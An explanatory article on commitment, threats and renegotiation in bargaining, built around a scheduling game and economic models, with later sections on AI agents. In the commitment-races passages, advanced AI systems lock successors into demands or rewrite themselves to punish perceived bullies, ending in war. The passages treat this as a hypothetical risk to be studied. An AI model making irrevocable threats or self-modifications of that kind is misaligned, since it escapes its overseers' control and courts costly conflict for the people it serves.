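# Renegotiation and Commitment in Bargaining Between Rational or Artificial Agents

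## What commitment and renegotiation mean in bargaining

Bargaining is any attempt by two or more parties to settle a dispute over resources. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni applies the term to litigation, algorithmic trading and diplomacy between national AI projects, as well as to haggling over a price. A bargainer can often gain by making a commitment, a step that binds it to a future action or leaves it worse off if it acts otherwise. For example, a shop assistant with no authority to give discounts will sell at full price to some customers who would have haggled with the owner.

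Commitment is risky because the other side may commit itself as well. Two parties that have bound themselves to incompatible demands end up in a conflict that neither wanted. They then have a reason to renegotiate, which means replacing the course of action they had agreed on, committed to or expected with another that both accept. Economists have studied renegotiation in contracts and in long-running relationships, where partners may prefer to forgive a breach that they had agreed to punish. More recently, AI researchers have studied it in software agents that can read one another's code. In all of these settings, the chance to repair a bad outcome later can affect what the parties demand at the start, sometimes for the worse.

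### The Scheduling Game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions between rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. For example, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people, here called Ana and Ben, who want to meet and must each pick one of three time slots. They meet only if they pick the same slot, so they may miss each other despite wanting to meet. Ana likes slot 1 best, Ben likes slot 2 best, and both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all. In the paper, an AI assistant negotiates for each of them as a delegate (a person or AI system that bargains on another's behalf), but for now it is simpler to treat each person and their assistant as one party.

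| | Ben: slot 1 | Ben: slot 2 | Ben: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much each party values an outcome. Ana's comes first in each pair. When a party is unsure what will happen, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

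A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other does. If Ben is going to slot 2, Ana's best response is slot 2, which gives her a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone best responds to the others, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Meeting in slot 1 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is meeting in slot 2 or slot 3. Choosing different slots is not an equilibrium, because Ana would do better by switching to Ben's slot.

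An equilibrium can still be inefficient. Suppose Ana and Ben are both heading for slot 3 and they move the meeting to slot 1. Ana's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and Ben's stays at 1. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and here only slots 1 and 2 qualify. Moving from slot 2 to slot 1 helps Ana but hurts Ben, and moving back does the reverse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this kind of conflict the "distributional" side of bargaining, as distinct from the "efficiency" side, the search for changes that benefit both. Ana and Ben have to handle both sides together, because a dispute over whether to use slot 1 or slot 2 can leave them with no meeting.

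A demand is the share or outcome that a party insists on, such as slot 1 for Ana. The disagreement outcome is what the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Conflict is the costly outcome that follows when demands are incompatible and nobody yields. In this game, conflict and the disagreement outcome are the same, but in a labour dispute or a war, conflict may leave both sides worse off than if they had walked away.

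A threat is a declared intention to make the other party worse off unless it complies. Ben makes a threat if he says he will go to slot 2 even after seeing Ana settled in slot 1. Carrying it out would give him 0, while joining her would give him 1. Schelling paid particular attention to threats like Ben's, which the threatener would rather not carry out, because they are hard to believe unless the threatener is committed to carrying them out.

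The meeting can fail even if neither party is reckless. Suppose they choose simultaneously, and Ana thinks that Ben will yield and pick slot 1 with probability *p*, and will otherwise pick slot 2. Slot 1 then gives her 3*p* on average and slot 2 gives her 1 − *p*, so she does better to insist on slot 1 whenever *p* is greater than one quarter. The same reasoning applies to Ben and slot 2. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will yield, each does best to insist, and both get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues are concerned with failures of this kind, in which every party does the best it can given its beliefs but the result is not a Nash equilibrium.

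### Talk, promises and commitments

The obvious remedy is to talk first. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses its title as the name for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Such messages can still be useful. If Ana says "I'm going to slot 1" and Ben believes her, he will go there, which gives her a reason to go there too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing because the speaker has an incentive to act on it once the listener believes it. A message is self-committing if the announced action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium, as they do for each of the three slots.

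If Ana announces slot 1 and Ben announces slot 2, their announcements cancel out, though either would have been credible alone. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way on a pavement. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, had already found that in games of this type talk helps but cannot achieve full coordination if the parties' interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin also report Rabin's result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give up and let the other choose. For Ana and Ben that minimum is 1, but it holds only if they remain free to give up, which a commitment can prevent.

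Suppose Ana signs a contract with a client under which she pays a penalty, worth 2 on the payoff scale, if she meets anyone else during slots 2 or 3. Meeting Ben in slot 2 would now give her 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than not meeting him. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. If Ben learns of the contract in time, he knows she will not come to slot 2, and his best response is slot 1. If he learns of it too late, Ana has given up her ability to yield and gained nothing. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a driver visibly throwing out the steering wheel.

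Schelling distinguishes this kind of commitment from a promise, which is made to the other party in the bargain and which that party can cancel. Ana's contract works against Ben because only her client can waive the penalty. Promises matter when an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. A single meeting in slot 1 needs no promise, since neither party gains by going elsewhere. But if Ben accepts slot 1 this week in return for slot 2 next week, he needs some assurance, because by next week Ana will have had her half of the exchange and could hold out for slot 1 again.

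Commitments can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional commitment, such as "always slot 1", fixes an action regardless of what anyone else does. With a conditional commitment, the action depends on what others do or have committed to. DiGiovanni and colleagues study conditional commitments in program games, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Ben might submit a program that picks slot 1 if Ana's program is "always slot 1", and otherwise picks slot 2, his favourite. This seems prudent because Ben holds out for slot 2 against anyone who might give way, but avoids a clash with an opponent who cannot.

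It also makes "always slot 1" an attractive program for Ana to submit, since Ben's program yields to it. If Ana thinks Ben is likely enough to be prudent in this way, her best choice is the unconditional program. Ben may reason the same way about Ana and submit "always slot 2". The two programs then clash and both parties get 0. Being able to make conditional commitments therefore does not guarantee that the parties avoid conflict, even when each program can read the other perfectly, because each party must choose its program without knowing what the other will submit.

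### Judging a rule before and after

Much of the disagreement about renegotiation arises because people judge it at different times. They can judge a rule ex ante, before they know the facts that will determine how it turns out, or ex post, once they know those facts.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to toss a coin, with heads for slot 1 and tails for slot 2. Ex ante, each expects (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, twice what slot 3 would give them, so both gain by agreeing. Ex post, one has 3 and the other has 1, and the loser would like to toss again. The winner would refuse, and no change from the chosen slot would benefit both. If the loser could reopen the agreement anyway, neither would expect to gain much by making it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same logic to agreements about the world after a possible explosion in AI capabilities. Some of these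 deals benefit everyone only while the parties share their uncertainty about the future, so waiting for the facts can make such deals impossible.

After demands clash, it is easy to see ex post that renegotiating would benefit both parties. Ana is in slot 1 and Ben is in slot 2, so both have 0, and moving the meeting to slot 3 gives each of them 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this move as their first example of renegotiation. They also point out that a gain for both ex post does not settle whether each party would choose, ex ante, to be a bargainer who renegotiates. A party might reject the improvement in advance because it fears losing bargaining power.

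### The tension between binding and revising

A commitment influences the other side only if they expect it to hold. But once the two sides' demands have clashed, the commitment has failed, and both may gain by changing it. Schelling described this problem for threats. After a threat fails to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment behind it, though they will disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. However, any loophole the threatened party can see beforehand makes the threat less credible.

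The Scheduling Game shows how the prospect of renegotiation can change demands. Suppose Ana and Ben know in advance that they will meet in slot 3 if their choices don't match. If Ana yields and picks slot 2, she now gets 1 whatever Ben does. If she insists on slot 1, she gets 3 when Ben yields and 1 when he doesn't. Insisting used to make sense for her only if the chance of Ben yielding was greater than one in four, but now she does at least as well by insisting as by yielding, however small that chance is.

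Whether renegotiation is good for Ben depends on what Ana would otherwise have done. If they would have clashed anyway, it gives him 1 instead of 0. But suppose Ana would have expected him to stand firm and gone to slot 2, leaving him a payoff of 3. With slot 3 guaranteed as a fallback, she may as well insist, and if she does, Ben gets 1. Renegotiation improves the outcome of every clash, but here it leaves Ben 2 worse off because it causes a clash that would not otherwise have happened.

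AI systems may face a more severe form of the same difficulty. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that they could make credible commitments by deploying subagents with instructions that others can audit. He imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each can verify what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in the demand, for a total of 120%.

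A natural fix would be for each AI to commit to 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the agenda, doubts that this is enough. Each AI might expect a rival that sees the escape clause to exploit it by demanding more, and might therefore keep its commitment unconditional. Escape clauses may still work in some cases, but a bargainer has to consider how its willingness to back down will affect the demands it faces, as well as how much it would save in a clash.

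One response is for each party to set its demand as if renegotiation were unavailable, and only then decide what to do if the demands clash. Ana would still go to slot 2 whenever she would have gone there without the fallback, and Ben could accept slot 3 as a remedy for real clashes without giving up the 3 he would otherwise have had.

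## How irrevocable commitments win concessions and cause conflict

### Gaining by giving up options

When two people haggle over a price, there is usually a range of prices that both would prefer to no sale. Schelling observed that logic alone cannot pick a point in this range, because at any price at least one side would have conceded more, and the other side knows it. In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Suppose the seller would accept that rather than lose the sale. The buyer can say $16,000 is his limit, but it isn't true and the seller has no reason to believe it.

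Schelling described how a buyer can make it true that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. Schelling's essay, which he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is largely about when this works.

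Like Ana's contract with her client, the bet works only if the other side learns of it in time, which is one reason negotiators commit themselves in public. Schelling describes union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders could then lose their jobs if they compromised, and management can see this. A party that has no public to commit itself to may respond by insisting on secret talks.

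The commitment also has to be hard to undo, and a contract may not be enough. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so he would be better off taking the money, and the buyer would lose his commitment. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would specialize in holding such contracts and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

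An opponent can also attack a commitment by argument. If a union has sworn to accept no less than a raise in line with "productivity", management can point out that the word has several meanings. This weakens the union's position, but it may also help a union that wants to settle, by giving it an excuse to concede without seeming to break its word.

The order in which parties commit also matters. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, because the other party can only accept or go without a deal. He compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A successful commitment leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent a failed deal. Committing first can also protect the target of a threat. A police officer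 who writes a driver's number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to him has nothing left to concede if he threatens her.

Suppose the parties bargain by letter, and a commitment binds its author once signed. The buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter, which commits to accepting no less than $19,000, is still in the post. Neither can retreat, and a sale that would have benefited both falls through. Schelling noted that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, since no letter can deter it from committing. But if both parties are unreachable, each can only guess whether the other has signed.

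### Why both sides try it

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, showed why sensible bargainers may risk crossed letters rather than hold back, using a model in which an attempt to commit can fail. A simplified version shows the main mechanism.

Ana and Ben are dividing a pie of size 1. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one of them succeeds, that person gets the whole pie, because the other does no worse by yielding than by refusing. If both succeed, their demands conflict and both get nothing. If neither succeeds, they split the pie equally.

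Suppose Ben makes no attempt. Ana gets 1/2 if she makes none either. If she tries, she gets 1 with probability *q* and 1/2 otherwise, which averages (1 + *q*)/2, so trying gains her *q*/2. Now suppose Ben does try. If Ana makes no attempt, she gets half the pie when his fails, or (1 − *q*)/2 on average. If she tries as well, she gets the whole pie when hers succeeds and his fails, and half when both fail. That averages *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2, which simplifies to (1 − *q*²)/2. Trying now gains her *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is still positive for any *q* between 0 and 1. At *q* = 0.8, the expected payoffs are:

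| | Ben tries | Ben doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana tries** | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| **Ana doesn't try** | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. Both attempts succeed with probability *q*², or 0.64. Each party's expected payoff is 0.18, compared with 0.50 if neither had tried.

This argument depends on the chance that a commitment fails. If commitments always held and Ben was sure to attempt one, Ana would gain nothing by attempting her own, since she would get zero either way. If his may fail, she has a reason to try even when she is certain he will, because hers may hold when his doesn't.

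Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumptions are slightly different. Making a commitment has a small cost *c*, and they solve the game by iterated strict dominance, which means repeatedly eliminating any option that does worse than another against everything the opponent might still do, until no more can be eliminated. When *q* is below 1, a single outcome survives, and its probability of conflict is *q*². The cost has to be low, however. In the simplified version, if Ben tries to commit, trying is still the better response only when *c* is less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2. That limit is 0.08 at *q* = 0.8 but only about 0.005 at *q* = 0.99.

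Ellingsen and Miettinen find that three outcomes survive when commitments never fail. One party takes everything in two of them, and conflict is likely in the third. The simplified game has an equilibrium like the third, in which each party randomises between trying to commit and not trying. If Ben tries with probability *p* and trying costs *c*, Ana expects 1 − *p* − *c* from trying and (1 − *p*)/2 from not trying. These are equal when *p* = 1 − 2*c*. With a cost of 0.05, each party tries 90% of the time and they clash 81% of the time.

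A small fee for making commitments can increase conflict, because it discourages modest commitments more than greedy ones. Suppose Ana and Ben could each commit to half the pie at no cost, and that *q* is 0.8. If Ben does so, Ana can do the same and be sure of 0.50. Demanding everything would give her only 0.26 on average, because she would usually clash with him. Commitments to half are therefore stable. If there is a small fee, however, Ana does better not to commit, since she would get half the pie anyway. Ben then faces an opponent with no commitment, so he should demand everything.

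*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) traces this line of work to Crawford's 1982 model, in which both sides make aggressive, incompatible commitments when the chance of success is low enough. It credits Ellingsen and Miettinen with showing that a small cost can make an impasse considerably more likely.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Perea, notes that the result applies when the parties can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. It also depends on each party having a veto. Miettinen and Vanberg studied groups of three or more in which each member can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than some minimum share. If agreement has to be unanimous, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. If a proposal can pass with even one member opposed, every equilibrium of the kind they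 study is efficient, because members compete to be included in the winning coalition and one that demands too much risks being left out. That risk is absent in two-party bargaining, since neither side can reach a deal without the other.

In the one-shot game, incompatible commitments destroy the whole pie, but often the parties can keep talking. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments last for a random length of time. The two sides start with incompatible offers, wait until one side's commitment decays, and then agree. Conflict takes the form of delay, and the eventual terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

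### Holding out on a reputation for stubbornness

A bargainer may not need a way to bind itself if the other side thinks it might be stubborn. Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Abreu and Gul turned this idea into a model in 2000. Each party has some chance of being a stubborn type, which makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. Otherwise the party is flexible, but it can imitate the stubborn type for as long as it likes.

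Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 0.6 of the pie. If Ana reveals that she is flexible, Ben will hold out and she will end up with 0.4. She would rather pretend for a while that she cannot back down, in case he gives in first, and he reasons the same way. The result is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede while delay reduces what both will get.

The speed of concession follows from a balance of costs and gains. Let *a*ᵢ be party *i*'s demand and *r*ᵢ its discount rate, which measures how quickly delay reduces the value of a payoff to it. Party *j* can give in now and receive 1 − *a*ᵢ. Waiting for a short time *dt* costs it *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ)*dt*, because that payoff comes later. If party *i* gives in during the wait, *j* receives *a*ⱼ instead of 1 − *a*ᵢ, a gain of *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1. Call the rate at which *i* gives in λᵢ, so that this happens with probability λᵢ*dt*. Party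 *j* is willing to keep waiting, and also willing to stop, only if the cost equals the expected gain. This gives

λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

If two parties each demand 0.6 of the pie and have the same discount rate *r*, each concedes at a rate of 0.4*r*/0.2 = 2*r*. With a discount rate of 5% a month, that rate is 0.1 a month, and the chance that at least one gives in during a given month is about 18%. A flexible party can expect only 0.4, because it is indifferent between holding out and conceding immediately. Two flexible parties therefore expect 0.8 between them, and delay destroys the other 0.2.

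Ana's rate of concession depends on Ben's impatience and not on her own, because the rate has to be whatever keeps him willing to wait. If he is impatient, she must be likely to give in soon, so each month she holds out is stronger evidence that she never will. An impatient opponent therefore makes it easier to build a reputation for stubbornness.

A greedier demand makes it harder to build a reputation for stubbornness. Suppose Ben raises his demand to 0.8 while Ana still asks for 0.6, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The formula gives a concession rate of *r* for Ana and 0.5*r* for Ben, so her reputation grows twice as fast. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain of the other's stubbornness at the same moment, since a flexible party has no reason to keep waiting once it is certain. By the time Ana's chance of still holding out has fallen to 1 in 100, gradual concession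 alone would have lowered Ben's only to 1 in 10. He must make up the difference by conceding at the start with probability 90%. Ben still expects 0.4, as he did when he demanded 0.6, but Ana's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.56.

If the chance of stubbornness is 1 in 10,000 instead, Ben concedes at the start 99% of the time. The rarer stubborn types are, the less a party can achieve by asking for more than its opponent's position allows. Under some conditions, as the chance of stubbornness falls toward zero, payoffs approach those in Rubinstein's model, in which the parties take turns making offers. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the parties in that model agree immediately, on terms that depend on their relative impatience.

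Reputation can therefore restrain demands, because a reputation for greedy demands takes longer to establish. Commitments in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model lack this restraint, since a greedy commitment is just as likely to succeed as a modest one. Delay still remains in Abreu and Gul's model as long as there is a real chance that a bargainer is stubborn. Miettinen and Vanberg report that models of this type give different results on whether bargaining will be inefficient, and that in some of them agreement can be immediate even though either side might be stubborn.

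### Racing to commit before learning

Schelling's letter writers know whom they are dealing with, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that may bind themselves before they know anything about each other. He focuses on "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. If reputation matters little, such an agent will give in to a credible threat, since resisting would only make things worse. It will also threaten others when it expects them to give in. One consequentialist can therefore gain a great deal by committing first against another.

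Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of clock time. If Ana works out that Ben will insist on slot 2 in the Scheduling Game, her best response is to join him there. Had she committed to slot 1 before thinking about him, he might have worked that out and joined her. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about the other, because what they learn could lead them to yield. But each also has a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic.

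In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Neither intends to exploit anyone. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

Two standard definitions of a fair bargain, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, can conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a pie of size 1 and get nothing if they disagree, but Ben has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which gives each of them 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could receive. Ana could receive at most 1 and Ben 1/2, so she gets 2/3 and he gets 1/3. If Ana has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky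 solution and Ben to the Nash solution, she demands 2/3 and he demands 1/2. These demands add up to 7/6, more than the whole pie, and each party thinks the other is demanding more than is fair.

One objection is that capable systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early would make them choose while they still knew too little, so they might be less wise at that moment than we would expect. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI could alter its own code to make a commitment that no person could keep, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

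Part of the disagreement is about how credible AI commitments would be. Kokotajlo expects credibility to come much more easily to AI than to people. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more doubtful, because future systems that resemble today's neural networks may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Independently trained systems might be worse than people at showing that they are honest, since people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to cooperate. A much more capable arbitrator could verify commitments, or systems that understand each other could form chains of trust, but the essay finds practical problems with both. It also suggests that early systems might struggle to make credible commitments, while later ones might do it well if they redesign themselves to be more transparent.

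Conflict could still occur when agents cannot see each other's commitments, because an unseen commitment still binds the agent that made it. An AI that can rewrite its own goals but cannot prove that it has done so could end up in a clash without having been able to deter anyone. Whether it would make such a commitment depends on whether it recognises this problem in time.

### Whether updateless agents escape the race

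One proposed solution is to build agents that learning cannot weaken. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if another action looks better afterwards. In the standard example, someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (1,000 − 100)/2 = $450 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent still pays, whereas an agent that reconsiders after heads refuses, and so would not receive the $1,000 on tails.

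According to this argument, an updateless agent in a bargaining situation never needs to avoid information, because it decides in advance how to respond to anything it might learn, including that Ben has already committed himself. If its policy is to refuse him, learning about his commitment doesn't change that. And if Ben can predict the refusal, he gains nothing by racing to commit first. On this view, a rational agent can think about its opponent for as long as it likes without being forced to yield.

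However, the agent still has to choose its policy, and it does so using its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything. Suppose Ana and Ben can read each other's policies before they act in the Scheduling Game. Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben has the prudent policy described earlier, which yields only to "always slot 1", and a 60% chance that he will insist on slot 2 whatever she does. If her policy is to read his and go wherever he is going, she gets 1 in both cases. If her policy is to insist on slot 1 regardless, she gets 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so insisting is the better choice given her prior.

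If Ben has matching beliefs about Ana, he will also insist, and they will clash just as the two unconditional programs did. Updatelessness keeps new information from weakening their bargaining positions, but it also stops them from using that information to avoid conflict. The commitment race now depends on their priors, and no rule for when to respond to new information is best for all priors.

As a compromise, agents could update on their own reasoning but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking, so it would not rush into commitments out of ignorance. However, it would give way if it deduced that its opponent was committed, and a less scrupulous opponent could exploit that. The compromise works well if nearly everyone adopts it, but getting them to do so is itself a coordination problem.

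Another approach is to resist just enough to make racing unprofitable. Suppose Ben commits to slot 2 when he could have agreed to toss a coin for the slot, which would give him an average payoff of 2. If Ana joins him there with 60% probability, his expected payoff is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so he would have done better with the coin. Her policy deters Ben if he considers it before committing and accepts the coin as fair. If he thinks he is entitled to more than 2, he may regard her resistance as an attack and commit to punishing it, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two fairness standards.

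Greater intelligence may not prevent these conflicts. Some tasks get easier as an agent becomes more capable, but bargaining with an equally capable opponent is more like playing Go against a copy of oneself. Smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to take a larger share.

Still, a bad outcome is not inevitable. In the example above, Ana insists only because she thinks the chance that Ben will yield is above one in three. If many agents resisted pressure, and others knew it, her estimate would be lower and she would do better to accommodate him. Agents might also postpone thinking about what particular rivals will do until they have worked out a sound general approach to bargaining. Whether they would depends on their initial beliefs about each other, and there is little basis yet for predicting those beliefs.

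## Commitments that can be withdrawn at a cost or after a delay

Most commitments can be withdrawn at some loss. A union leader who has promised her members $2 can still sign for $1.80 and face their anger, and a firm can break a contract and pay damages. When both sides can back down, we might expect clashes to be rare, since at least one side should usually prefer that loss to a deadlock. Whether clashes are in fact rare depends largely on what each side knows about how much the other would lose by backing down.

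### Learning the cost of retreat too late

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models bargainers who choose their demands before they know the cost of backing down. Each then learns its own cost but not the other's, and both decide at the same time whether to hold out or back down.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a pie of size 1, and each can either demand 0.8 or make no demand. After making a demand, a party learns whether retreating would be ruinous, which happens with probability *q*, or would carry no penalty. If both made demands and only one retreats, that one gets 0.2 and the other gets 0.8. If both retreat, they split the pie equally, and if both hold, they get nothing. If only one made a demand, the other accepts 0.2. If neither did, they split the pie equally.

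Suppose each side has a probability *q* = 0.7 of being stuck with its demand, and both have demanded 0.8 of the pie. If Ana can retreat freely and expects Ben to retreat when he can, holding out gives her 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average. Retreating gives her 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.29, so she retreats, and Ben does the same when he can. They still lose the whole pie when both are stuck, which happens 49% of the time, and each expects only 0.255. But if Ben demands 0.8, Ana would get even less, 0.2, by making no demand. If Ben makes no demand, she gets 0.8 by demanding it and 0.5 otherwise. Each therefore does best to demand 0.8 whatever the other does, even though nearly half of their negotiations then fail.

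Making retreat easier helps less than it seems to. If *q* falls to 0.5, both parties are stuck only 25% of the time. But a party that can retreat freely now has a reason to bluff, because holding out against someone who retreats when he can is worth 0.4, while retreating is worth 0.35. In the symmetric equilibrium, a party that can retreat freely holds out one time in five. Each side therefore holds out 60% of the time, and they clash 36% of the time. In nearly a third of those clashes, at least one party could have retreated freely.

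In Crawford's model, a bargainer chooses whether to stand by its demand, whereas in the simplified version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, chance determines whether a commitment takes hold. A bargainer in Crawford's model can therefore refuse to retreat because of what it expects the other to choose.

### When both sides know what retreat costs

Chlass and Miettinen note that when the costs of retreating are instead common knowledge, and bargainers choose whether to retreat, the outcome is efficient and commitments typically affect only who gets what. One model behind this finding is in Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996), where each bargainer commits to a share of the pie and can later accept less at a cost. The final terms follow the Nash solution, with each party's gain counted after subtracting any cost of retreating. Muthoo proves that, under certain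 assumptions about these costs, there is a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of retreating.

The simplest case is a constant cost for each unit conceded, k_A for Ana and k_B for Ben. Suppose Ana demands *x* of a pie of size 1 and Ben demands the remaining 1 − *x*. If Ana raises her demand by a small amount *e*, one of them has to concede *e*. Ana would lose (1 + k_A)*e* by conceding, which is the lost pie plus the cost of going back on her demand. Ben would lose (1 + k_B)*e*. Because the Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, the one who concedes is whoever would lose the smaller fraction of their payoff. That fraction is (1 + k_A)*e*/*x* for Ana and (1 + k_B)*e*/(1 − *x*) for Ben.

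If Ana's fraction is larger, Ben concedes and her higher demand has paid off, so she will keep raising it. If Ben's is larger, he can do the same to her. Neither gains by asking for more only when the two fractions are equal:

(1 + k_A)/*x* = (1 + k_B)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = (1 + k_A)/(2 + k_A + k_B).

With k_A = 3 and k_B = 1, Ana gets 4/6, or two thirds. At an equal split, conceding 0.01 would lower Ana's payoff by 0.04, or 8%, while the same concession by Ben would lower his by 0.02, or 4%. Ben therefore concedes until Ana has two thirds, where conceding another 0.01 would lower either player's own payoff by 6%.

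In this equilibrium neither side incurs a cost of retreat, because their demands are compatible. The costs affect the split only by determining what would happen if someone demanded more. If the costs are equal, the parties split the pie evenly, however high the costs are. Each side therefore has a reason to raise its own cost of retreat. Ana would get five sixths if she could raise k_A to 9, and Ben could restore the equal split by raising k_B to 9. *Commitment Tactics* (1999) quotes Schelling on diplomats who raise their cost of retreat by stirring up opinion at home before a negotiation. If such campaigns use up resources, the parties can waste resources on them even when they always reach a deal, and the formula leaves this out.

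Muthoo's model also cannot produce conflict, because the Nash solution always selects an agreement that benefits both parties if one exists. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) instead lets the parties bargain indefinitely, and finds that they either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and wait until one makes a costly concession.

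In Dutta's model, a bargainer's ability to commit depends on the demand it faces, and a larger demand can remove its reason to back down. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a surplus of 1, and Ana loses 0.15 if she backs down. If Ben demands 0.8, backing down leaves her with 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, which is better than the 0 she would get by holding out. If he demands 0.9, backing down would leave her with 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so she holds out.

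### Contracts with a price for leaving

Parties can agree in advance that whoever withdraws from a commitment will compensate the other. The cost of withdrawing then benefits the other party, whereas the anger that a union leader faces benefits neither. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed this arrangement for software agents that make contracts on behalf of different owners. Either side can leave a "leveled commitment" contract by paying a penalty fixed when the contract was made. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, and a penalty of zero lets either side leave freely. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001), a fuller version of the work, showed that both parties can gain from such a contract even when each decides strategically whether to leave.

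An alternative to allowing withdrawal is a contingency contract, which lists what each side must do in every possible future. Sandholm and Lesser argue that the agents' owners may not know all the relevant events, that the list becomes unmanageable as events combine, and that an agent may lie about an event that only it observes. If each agent can instead withdraw by paying a penalty, it can respond to what it learns without proving anything to the other.

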